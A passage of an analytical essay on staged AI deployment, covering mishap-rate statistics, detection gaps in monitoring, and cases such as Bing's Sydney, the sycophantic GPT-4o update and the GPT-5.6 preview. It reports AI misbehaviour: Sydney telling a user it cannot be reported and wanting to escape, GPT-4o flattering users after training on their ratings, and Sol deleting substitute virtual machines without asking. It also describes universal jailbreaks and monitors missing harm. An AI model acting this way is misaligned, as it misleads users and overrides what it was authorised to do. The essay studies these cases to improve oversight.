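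More use without mishaps cannot raise this limit, because the calculation still assumes a rate of ε even after a billion good outcomes. Bishop and colleagues suggest that developers lower ε with other evidence gathered at the same time, such as simulations and formal verification of some properties. If some mishaps are unavoidable and tolerable, the developer must forecast how many will occur, which requires a different calculation.

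The original method also fails after a single mishap. The mishap proves that the system has a fault, and because the developer has said nothing about how bad a faulty system might be, the worst-case confidence drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this as the right response when people trusted a product because they believed it had no serious design faults. They would expect its makers to withdraw it, fix the fault and start again with a new prior.

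Salako and Muhammad show how an assessor can continue after a failure. The assessor must commit to more in advance, by stating the probability that the failure rate lies in each of at least three ranges. In one of their examples, the assessor wants 99 per cent confidence that a system will handle its next 46 requests correctly. The system must first handle 46,861 requests without a failure, or 52,320 in total if one of them fails. If the assessor instead assumed that all failure rates were equally likely, which seems cautious but isn't, the totals would be only 4,602 and 9,229.

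### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a professor who works on automated vehicle safety, rejects using early mishap-free operation to justify more operation. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that this puts other road users at undue risk. He made the same criticism of phased deployment and of "probably perfect" arguments, which start from a high probability that the system has no fault. He concluded in his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will".

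A simple example supports him. A car that killed someone on average once every million miles would be about 90 times as deadly as a human driver, yet it would have a 90 per cent chance of covering its first 100,000 miles without a death. If the company took a death-free start as grounds to drive another million miles, the chance of a death would be 63 per cent. The people sharing the road would bear this risk so that the company could find out whether its car was safe, and many of them would not know they were part of a test.

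Koopman proposed building up confidence through the safety case instead. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. His earlier slides (Koopman, 2021) pair such arguments with safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. His examples include how often a car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian, how often several sensors fail together, and how many defects turn up in maintenance.

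A coding agent's safety case might claim that the agent asks before deleting anything outside its project, that the permission system blocks any such deletion the agent doesn't ask about, and that users read the requests they approve. The developer can check each claim during a phase and may find that one is false before any customer loses a file. If users were approving every request within half a second, for example, a clean record would no longer be enough to justify widening access.

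Bishop and colleagues have a partial answer. Their method still requires a developer to make a safety case, because the value of θ needs evidence to support it. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, described the same approach, in which evidence that developers followed good standards supports a probability of fault-freeness, which in turn supports a cautious forecast. Bishop and colleagues can also argue that no one can prove extremely high safety without extensive use, so someone has to decide how much use to allow first. Their calculation at least limits that use according to a stated level of risk.

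But the answer depends on a sound estimate of θ, which is the weakest part of the method. Rushby proposed an experiment to test whether a probability can be inferred from the standards a developer followed. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledged that general evidence about how well development methods prevent faults was not widely available. If a developer sets θ at 90 per cent when 60 per cent would be justified, every later phase will be too large, and the clean records from those phases will do little to correct the mistake.

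Koopman's objection is strongest for the first phase and for very large expansions, where the public relies on the developer's prior judgement. It is weaker for a phase no larger than past use, where the record contributes more. It is also weaker when the people at risk have agreed to take part and can undo the damage, as when engineers try a coding agent on files they have backed up. His alternative, a safety case, can omit a hazard that nobody thought of, and none of its indicators would then measure that hazard. A developer could use both the calculation and a safety case, and treat an indicator that exceeds its limit as a reason to lower θ even without a mishap.

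### When the records lack detail

A developer that tries to be cautious can still reach the wrong conclusion if its records are not detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a classifier such as the safety monitor in a self-driving car, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They compared assessors who knew which kind of failure had occurred with assessors who knew only the total number of failures.

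The missing detail made no difference until there was a failure, when it changed the amount of further evidence needed by a factor of about 1,000. In their illustration, the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the monitor makes no more than about one error in nine billion decisions. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error, and the assessor's confidence drops below the required 95 per cent. An assessor who doesn't know the type of error could regain that level after roughly 10 billion more correct decisions, while one who does would need about 10 trillion. If that assessor also had no evidence that good monitors make both kinds of error at least occasionally, no number of correct decisions would be enough.

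The reason is that a good monitor might almost never make one particular kind of error. If good monitors almost never miss a danger, a single miss is strong evidence that the monitor being assessed is not a good one. An assessor who sees only "one error" in the log cannot draw that conclusion. The calculation with coarse data is conservative given what the log records, but it does not allow for the missing information about the type of each error. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failures that fits the log and using the lowest result. For two failures of unknown type, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, and one of each.

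The same problem could arise with the classifiers that block dangerous requests to an AI model. A false alarm inconveniences a legitimate user, whereas a miss may help an attacker, so a phase report that lists only "one safeguard error" gives too little information for deciding on the next phase. Finding out which error occurred can take effort. When a car's monitor brakes and no crash follows, somebody has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to judge whether the braking was necessary. Similarly, to judge whether a blocked request was dangerous, a developer has to keep enough of the exchange. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are correct, so errors in them would add uncertainty that their figures do not include.

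## What developers monitor during a phase

A phase with no reported mishaps is weaker evidence of safety when the developer may have missed some. To interpret it, the developer has to work out whether the records would have captured a mishap and whether anyone who saw it there would have told the people who decide on the next phase.

### From an event to a decision

If a chatbot encourages a user to stop taking prescribed medicine, the developer probably has a log of the conversation, unless it has agreed with a customer not to keep one. An automatic classifier scans the log and flags it if it resembles a harm the classifier learned to recognise. Human reviewers read some of the flagged conversations and label each one, for instance as a false alarm, a minor breach of the rules or a mishap. They pass the serious cases to someone who can change the system or delay the wider release.

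The user can also report the conversation. This can reveal a problem the classifier missed, but someone in customer support still has to understand the report and send it to the right team.

The detection probability d is the chance that a mishap makes it all the way to the person who decides. If n is the exposure and p is the mishap rate, then:

expected number of observed mishaps = n × p × d

The table follows the mishaps in an invented preview of 200,000 conversations, with a true rate of one in 10,000 and no user reports.

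| Step | Share that gets through | Expected mishaps left |
|---|---|---|
| The mishap happens | | 20 |
| The log keeps the whole conversation | 90% | 18 |
| The classifier flags it | 20% | 3.6 |
| A reviewer reads it | 25% | 0.9 |
| The reviewer recognises the harm | 80% | 0.72 |
| The reviewer escalates it | 70% | 0.5 |

In this example, the chance d that the decision-maker hears of any given harm is about 2.5 per cent. Twenty users have been harmed, yet there is a 60 per cent chance that the decision-maker hears of none of them. With detection this weak, 200,000 conversations with no reported mishaps rule out only mishap rates above about one in 1,700. If every mishap were detected, the 3/p rule would put that limit at about one in 67,000.

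The steps also affect each other. If the developer makes the classifier more sensitive, so that it catches 80 per cent of mishaps but flags four times as many conversations, the share of flagged conversations that the same reviewers can read falls to a quarter of what it was. The two changes cancel out, so d stays the same. To raise d, the developer has to hire more reviewers or reduce the false alarms.

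A developer can estimate d by planting known harmful conversations and counting how many its monitoring flags, but this works only for harms it already has in mind. The developer can also have people read a random sample of conversations, flagged or not, which may reveal unexpected problems. But a random sample of 1,000 conversations has only about a one in ten chance of including a mishap that happens once in 10,000, so this method suits common faults better than rare ones.

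### Bing Chat: a complaint that went nowhere

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, as a preview for a limited group of users. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the company had been testing a predecessor, code-named Sydney, in India since late 2020.

On 23 November 2022, a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot Sydney had become rude. When the user threatened to report it, Sydney allegedly replied, "You cannot report me to anyone", and added that nobody would listen. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they closely resembled those users saw in February 2023.

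Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). The customer service representative on the forum didn't understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing. After the public launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, claimed that nobody had complained while Sydney ran in several markets for a year. He later admitted his team seemed to have missed some cases.

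The complaint on the support forum seems not to have reached the engineers. Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, guessed that nobody on the relevant teams had seen the thread because it was too strange for anyone to pass on. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) suggests instead that Microsoft had spent months trying to fix such replies. However, in the statement it quotes, the company says only that lessons from the earlier tests had informed the new Bing. That could be true even if nobody had acted on this complaint, and Parakhin's admission suggests that nobody had.

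#### What came out in long conversations

Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) reported that Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* and the newsletter writer Ben Thompson published bizarre, winding conversations with the chatbot in its first public week. The chatbot told Roose that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him.

Microsoft's post *The new Bing & Edge* described that week's findings from testing in more than 169 countries. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its intended tone. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Parakhin told Willison that his team had initially missed one way this could happen. A user could make rude or strange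 statements over several turns until the model lost track of who had said what and began predicting the user's next message instead of replying.

Around 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day. It reported in its announcement, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

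That percentage understates how important long conversations were for monitoring. A reviewer who read 100 conversations at random would have had a 37 per cent chance of seeing none that long. Long conversations also contain a far larger share of the messages than their number suggests. If they averaged 60 messages and the rest averaged six, that 1 per cent of conversations would contain about 9 per cent of all messages. Microsoft could have sampled by length, reading as many 50-message conversations as five-message ones.

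Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), its account of the product's safeguards, describes many rounds of red-teaming before the preview. It also describes a method for measuring harmful content in which experts wrote templates for risky conversations, one AI system played the user and GPT-4 labelled the results. The measures it names cover jailbreaks, harmful content and claims unsupported by the search results. These measures may all miss a chatbot that slowly becomes hostile or declares its love. Microsoft wrote that it learned about the problem with very long sessions during the preview.

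Users of the preview found such things quickly. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that they "would be impossible to discover in the lab", but a tester who kept typing for two hours could probably have found them too. A user in India seems to have found them months earlier with an older model. Microsoft already had a small group of real users, and needed a better way to hear from them.

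The limit on turns reduced the harm, but it also kept Microsoft from gathering evidence of how the chatbot behaved after the fifth turn. The company raised the limits in small steps, first to six turns per conversation, according to Microsoft, and by 24 February to 100 turns a day. In effect, it was staging the rollout a second time, by length of conversation instead of number of users.

### GPT-4o: a fault that users liked

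In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the mistake, describes in unusual detail how the company reviews an update.

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before any customer uses it. Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also talked to it at length, which the company calls "vibe checks". Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with some sensitive subjects such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a developer gives the new version to a small group of users chosen at random, leaves the others on the old one and compares the two groups' averages. Because the choice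 is random, a clear difference probably comes from the update.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in the *New York Times*, cites four employees who said that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers, though, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

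Accounts differ on how clearly testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If OpenAI is right, the warning was too vague to classify, but if the reporters are right, the team had classified the fault correctly and the people in charge of the launch gave it too little weight.

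OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried it, and later said that launching it was the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

OpenAI described the choice as whether subjective impressions alone were enough reason to withhold an update with good results. It could also have delayed the launch and tested for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI was already working on its own.

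#### Why the A/B test could not find it

OpenAI had added a new reward signal to the model's training, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It then used the same kind of rating to judge the model in an A/B test. A model that had learned to please users would do well on that test, so the test was a poor independent check.

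A larger test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked being flattered, because d in the formula was close to zero for this fault.

#### Four days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. Some users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. When one mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The same model had done well in the A/B test, perhaps because an average rating hides a few strong objections and a thumbs-down, unlike a written complaint, can't explain what is wrong.

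By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version. The rollout had taken about a day, which left little time to learn from a partial release before the update reached everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

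Earlier, in March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no one else had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. These users' experiences therefore reached the company through email rather than through its monitoring.

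#### What OpenAI promised and what it has reported since

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability, personality and other behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, announce even small updates, and sometimes add an "alpha" phase for volunteers to give direct feedback.

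In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the main GPT-5 chat model a sycophancy score of 0.052 in offline evaluations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. The company's A/B tests had missed sycophancy in a failed update four months earlier. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured it in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found it 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

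The results are preliminary, and OpenAI reported the size of the reduction but not the underlying rates or the number of answers sampled. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the graders used in training and testing missed the same kinds of sycophancy, the model could have learned to produce those kinds, much as GPT-4o had learned to produce answers that users rated thumbs-up.

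In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described an update for conversations with people in distress. More than 170 mental health experts worked on the update, and OpenAI reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. It also created new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

None of these figures shows whether OpenAI has used the alpha phase or given its testers a stronger say. In 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, which is consistent with the promise to let bad behaviour block a launch. But that model posed a more obvious danger than flattery, so the case gives little evidence of how OpenAI would now treat a popular update that a few testers disliked.

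### Satisfaction and harm

The GPT-4o update was an unusually visible example of a general problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI model. The people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so a developer that looked only at ratings and return visits would have chosen the model that gave worse advice.

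The same pattern appears in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead users to false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

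Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI noted, and an assistant that nobody likes is not very useful. But satisfaction ratings can't measure harm that users find pleasant. They can also miss problems in a small number of long conversations. Microsoft reported that 71 per cent of early ratings for Bing's AI-generated answers were positive (Bloomberg put the figure at 77 per cent), but an average over all answers gives little information about the few conversations that went on for hours.

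Developers could model a better measure on one from aviation. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines a safety indicator as a metric with a threshold over a stated amount of exposure. Its example, for aircraft that steer themselves on the ground, is no more than one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. For a chatbot, developers might take a random sample of 1,000 answers to requests for personal advice and require that reviewers, who don't know which version wrote each answer, judge no more than 5 per cent to be sycophantic.

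Such a check does not need a large test. If the old version gives sycophantic answers 5 per cent of the time and the new one 10 per cent, about 430 answers from each version, taken from different users, give the developer an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Even a small A/B test on a service with hundreds of millions of users should supply that many. OpenAI's test was probably large enough to reveal the sycophancy if somebody had measured it.

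Fixing the threshold beforehand makes it harder for the developer to explain away a bad result when the launch is near. It also helps against what safety engineers call practical drift, in which operators relax safeguards a little at a time and take the absence of accidents as a sign that the danger hasn't grown. When Microsoft raised Bing's turn limits, for example, a week without reported problems would have been little evidence of safety unless somebody was checking the longest conversations the new limits allowed.

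Indicators cover only the harms that someone has named, which is why the testers' vague unease about GPT-4o mattered. A developer could commit in advance to running a targeted test before launch whenever its expert testers object to an update. Testers could then raise a concern without having to prove it, and the company would not have to cancel an update just because somebody disliked its tone.

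### What companies disclose about their monitoring

Sharma and colleagues show what a company can learn from large numbers of conversations. They used Clio, a tool that uses AI models to analyse conversations and describe patterns across groups of them, so researchers don't have to read users' private messages. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of a severely vulnerable user.

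Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to one conversation at a time, so they could miss a user becoming steadily more dependent over 50 conversations, since each might look harmless. They also usually couldn't see what people did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. They found some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI and later regretted it, but only because those users came back and wrote about it.

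Their work also shows why developers should be careful with trends in user feedback. In conversations that users submitted with ratings, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The model may have changed, people may have come to trust it more, or different people may have begun submitting feedback. A preview that admits new groups every few weeks would have the same difficulty, because its mix of users keeps changing.

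Developers use automatic analysis partly because they have limited capacity for human review. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day and flags one in 1,000. If a reviewer can read 200 a day, the company needs 500 reviewers to read everything it flags. An AI classifier can examine all the flagged conversations, but the company needs to know how often the classifier is wrong. Microsoft refined its instructions to GPT-4 until the model's labels agreed well with those of human reviewers. Such agreement shows that the model can replace the reviewers on similar conversations, but not that either would recognise a new kind of harm.

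OpenAI's system cards contain more about tests before release than about monitoring during it. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that the results in these cards come from offline evaluations except where noted. The tests have become more realistic. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for prohibited content using conversations that resembled real use, with many exchanges and in several languages, which should help with problems like Bing's. Even so, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that a psychiatrist who had helped test GPT-5 praised its responses to mental health problems but found that it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

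After GPT-5's release, OpenAI also analysed a sample of real conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15 per cent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures are shares of users, unlike the "hundreds of actors" that OpenAI reported for GPT-3, but they do not measure how often the chatbot made users' conditions worse.

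Developers can estimate such rates more easily for a service with hundreds of millions of users than for a preview with a few hundred organisations. At a rate of 0.07 per cent, a preview with 1,000 users has about an even chance of including nobody with these signs. Business customers may also have stricter terms about who can read their data. Anthropic's updates on Project Glasswing did not give the number of sessions or the share that anyone reviewed. Outsiders can calculate n × p × d only if a developer publishes the exposure and some estimate of detection. Without those figures, a report of no serious incidents during a preview is consistent with either a safe model or the twenty unnoticed mishaps in the invented example.

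## Deciding when to widen access

Figures on exposure and detection help a developer only if someone has set the criteria they must meet before the next phase can begin. A gate is the decision to end one phase and begin the next, together with its criteria. A developer that writes the criteria after seeing the results can nearly always find some that the phase met.

### A gate for a coding agent

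Suppose 200 organisations are about to try a coding agent, and the developer hopes to open it to many more afterwards. Before the phase begins, the developer could write down:

1. a claim, that the agent destroys a file beyond recovery in fewer than one session in 10,000;
2. a minimum exposure of 60,000 sessions, spread over all 200 organisations and at least four weeks;
3. the harm measures, which are destroyed files, requests to delete something outside the project, and the share of requests that users approve within half a second;
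4. a stopping rule, that access stays as it is if the monitoring detects even one destroyed file;
5. the name of the person who decides, who should not be responsible for the product's sales;
6. a promise to record the results, the decision and the reasons, including any departure from the first five points.

By the 3/p rule, 30,000 clean sessions would support the claim if the developer noticed every destroyed file. In this example, planted test cases show that the monitoring catches only half of destroyed files, so the developer needs 60,000 clean sessions. In general, the developer needs 3/(p × d) clean sessions, where p is the mishap rate it wants to rule out and d is the probability of detecting a mishap.

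A stopping rule that allows no detected mishaps will sometimes hold back a good system. An agent that destroys a file once in 100,000 sessions has a tenth of the mishap rate the claim allows, but it still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one detected mishap in 60,000 sessions. If the developer allows one detected mishap, it needs about 95,000 sessions, and the chance of holding back this agent falls to 8 per cent.

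The developer has to choose in advance whether to require 60,000 sessions with no mishaps or 95,000 with at most one. Suppose it aims for 60,000 clean sessions, sees one mishap and only then decides to extend the phase to 95,000. An agent with a mishap rate of exactly one in 20,000 now has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing at one of the two points, instead of 5 per cent. The problem is much worse if the developer dismisses every mishap as a special case and restarts the count, because any agent, however bad, will eventually complete 60,000 clean sessions in a row. At a rate of one in 20,000, this takes about 380,000 sessions on average. Restarting the count is fair after a real repair, so the record should state what the developer changed and how it checked that the change worked.

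A vague warning is harder to ignore when one named person is responsible for the decision to widen access. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some of its testers were uneasy about it. Under this rule, someone would have had to sign a statement explaining why the good A/B test results outweighed the testers' unease.

### How controlled software rollouts do it

The percentage rollouts that online services use for ordinary software have gates of this kind. A company gives the new version to a random 1 per cent of its users, and a program compares their crashes, error messages, complaints and other signs of trouble with those of another random 1 per cent on the old version. If the new version does no worse, the company extends it to perhaps 5 per cent of users, then 25, then everyone. If it does clearly worse, the company stops the rollout.

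The size of each step determines which faults the company can find. Take a coding service with a million sessions a day, where users of the old version have to restore a lost file in one in 1,000 sessions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, the company needs about 23,500 sessions with each version. A 1 per cent rollout would provide them in two and a half days. For an event that happens once in 100,000 sessions, the company needs about 2.35 million sessions with each version, which would take 235 days at 1 per cent but only about nine at 25 per cent. By then, a new version that had doubled the rate would have caused about 47 such events.

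The early steps of a rollout can catch only common faults, so the company has to expose more people to find the rarer ones. This is tolerable if a rare fault deletes a file that users can restore.

Checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a single comparison of two equally good versions has a 5 per cent chance of showing a difference that isn't there. If the company compares them ten times, at equal intervals as the data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent. The company can bring the overall chance back down to 5 per cent by using a stricter level, about 1.1 per cent, for each comparison, but it then needs somewhat more data to detect a real difference.

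A missed fault harms people, whereas a false alarm only delays a launch, so a company could sensibly leave its safety alarms uncorrected for multiple testing and accept more false alarms. It should be strict when deciding to widen access, because a team that checks the dashboard every morning and widens access on the first good day will eventually get a good day by luck.

AI developers can use this method when they replace one model version with another, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in early A/B tests. But the comparison finds only differences, so it will not reveal a fault that both versions share. It also misses harm to people outside both groups. For example, if a user with the new version breaks into a hospital's computers, neither group's error rate will change. Hand-picked partners in a preview are not a random sample, so comparing them with everyone else would mix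 up the effect of the model with the effect of the selection.

In clinical trials, "phase" has a stricter meaning. A new drug usually goes first to a few dozen people, to find a tolerable dose, then to a few hundred patients, and then into a randomised comparison involving hundreds or thousands. The company writes the protocol in advance, an independent committee often reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping, and a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. The drug also stays the same from the first phase to the last, while AI developers often change their safeguards during a rollout. The process takes years, so it would be hard to apply to models that developers replace within months.

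### GPT-5.6: a preview at the government's request

OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026 and released them to the public on 9 July. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company started small partly because the US government had asked it to, and partly because its tests could not cover every way of using Sol, the most capable of the three models, or of combining it with other tools. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have held a preview without the government's request.

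The request came before the rules were finished. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days. The order allowed 60 days to work out the framework, according to NDTV Profit, and that period had not ended when the preview began. News reports differ on when the government's review would take place. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* describes a review before public release, which would allow a limited preview in the meantime. The Reuters report in TechCentral places the review before release to trusted partners, so even a limited preview would have to wait until it ended.

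#### Who chose the partners

About 20 organisations took part. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, which sounds as if it only notified the government. But The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that the government approved each organisation individually. Sam Altman seemed to confirm this when he wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

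OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners in other countries. Altman had already told his staff that it was not the company's preferred long-term approach, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). He was objecting to officials having a say over a model's first customers, not to government testing, which can be thorough without giving them that say.

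Fortune (2026) reported in June that the government limited access to keep the models' cyber abilities away from criminals and hostile states. Choosing partners on that basis is a sensible precaution, but the developer learns little about misuse from any vetted group.

OpenAI did not disclose the names or types of the partner organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Outsiders therefore can't compare the partners' work with the public's.

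#### What OpenAI planned to learn and what it published

OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards held back misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work reliably and efficiently. It planned to use the partners' feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks and delays before the wider release. These are good questions, and a developer could set numerical targets for both, but OpenAI named no acceptable share of wrongly blocked requests and no minimum amount of use. On timing, it said publicly only that it hoped to widen access "in the coming weeks".

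OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on the first day and promised an updated version at general availability. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. Neither its introduction nor its safeguards chapter gives the number of sessions the partners ran, the share of their legitimate requests that the safeguards blocked, or anything the partners found.

The one new point in the introduction is OpenAI's statement that it was taking a more conservative approach and that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Because this would interfere with some harmless work, users could retry a blocked request on a less capable model. In June OpenAI had expected to use the preview to reduce unnecessary blocking, but in July it explained why there would be a good deal of it. The partners' experience, the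 government's tests, or the red-teaming that continued throughout may have led to this approach. Fortune (2026) reported Altman as saying that OpenAI made many changes during its talks with officials.

Even a perfect record from the preview would have been limited evidence. If 20 organisations use a model and none encounters a particular fault, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault would appear at no more than about 14 per cent of similar organisations. The public release then gave ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users access to the models. With such a large increase in users, a clean preview could add almost nothing to OpenAI's confidence about rare mishaps.

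Some outsiders had used GPT-5.6 for much longer than the 13-day official preview, so the model had more exposure before release than the preview suggests. Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」一般提供開始、AI活用を次の段階へ* (2026) quotes one company head who had tested it for about a month and another, Pietro Schirano of MagicPath AI, who had tested it for months. But Schirano wrote that he hadn't needed to check his code in two months. A tester who stops checking can tell the developer that the model is pleasant to use, but is unlikely to notice the faults that matter most in deciding whether to widen access.

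#### How the gate opened

Wider access required a favourable decision from OpenAI and, in practice, from the government. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews severe risks, drew on an internal report on safeguards to make its recommendation. The company then determined that the safeguards were good enough for general availability. The system card names the group but not the person who made the final decision.

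The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the models while OpenAI met government officials. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the approval on 7 July, citing an unnamed source, and said that companies and the government were negotiating access to such models case by case. Reuters could not immediately verify the approval (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the launch date that night.

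On 8 July, the day before the public release began, OpenAI took one more step and posted that it was expanding preview access globally (Arora, 2026, *OpenAI confirms GPT-5.6 rollout after delay*). The public release then spread over about 24 hours. OpenAI could have caught a crash or a surge of false blocks in that time, but not a harm that takes a week to appear.

The strongest published evidence about the safeguards came from attempts to break them. Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found. OpenAI's own automated attacks produced one universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks before OpenAI improved the safeguards, and on none of them afterwards.

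The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours, although OpenAI had given it inside information that real attackers would lack. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. If OpenAI's condition for widening access had been a round of expert testing that found no universal jailbreak, the institute's results would not have met it.

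OpenAI may still have been right to release the models. It argued that a serious cyberattack takes many successful steps, that its other safeguards could interrupt an attack after a jailbreak, and that broad access would help defenders more than attackers. But without a criterion set beforehand, readers cannot tell whether the institute's findings met OpenAI's standard or whether OpenAI decided afterwards that they were acceptable.

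In simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it substituted three others without asking and shut down work in progress. OpenAI judged the absolute rate low and advised users to supervise the model, but it did not say what rate would have been too high.

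OpenAI came closest to fixing a claim in advance with what it calls deployment simulation. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and used another model to label the results. It then forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's turns would break OpenAI's harassment policy. Because the conversations came from ordinary ChatGPT use, they represent the public's requests far better than requests from 20 organisations could. OpenAI published the forecast on 26 June, before the preview had produced any results, and could check it against real use after the release. It could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method, but it promised to prioritise such checks.

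### Astra held back, Argon let through

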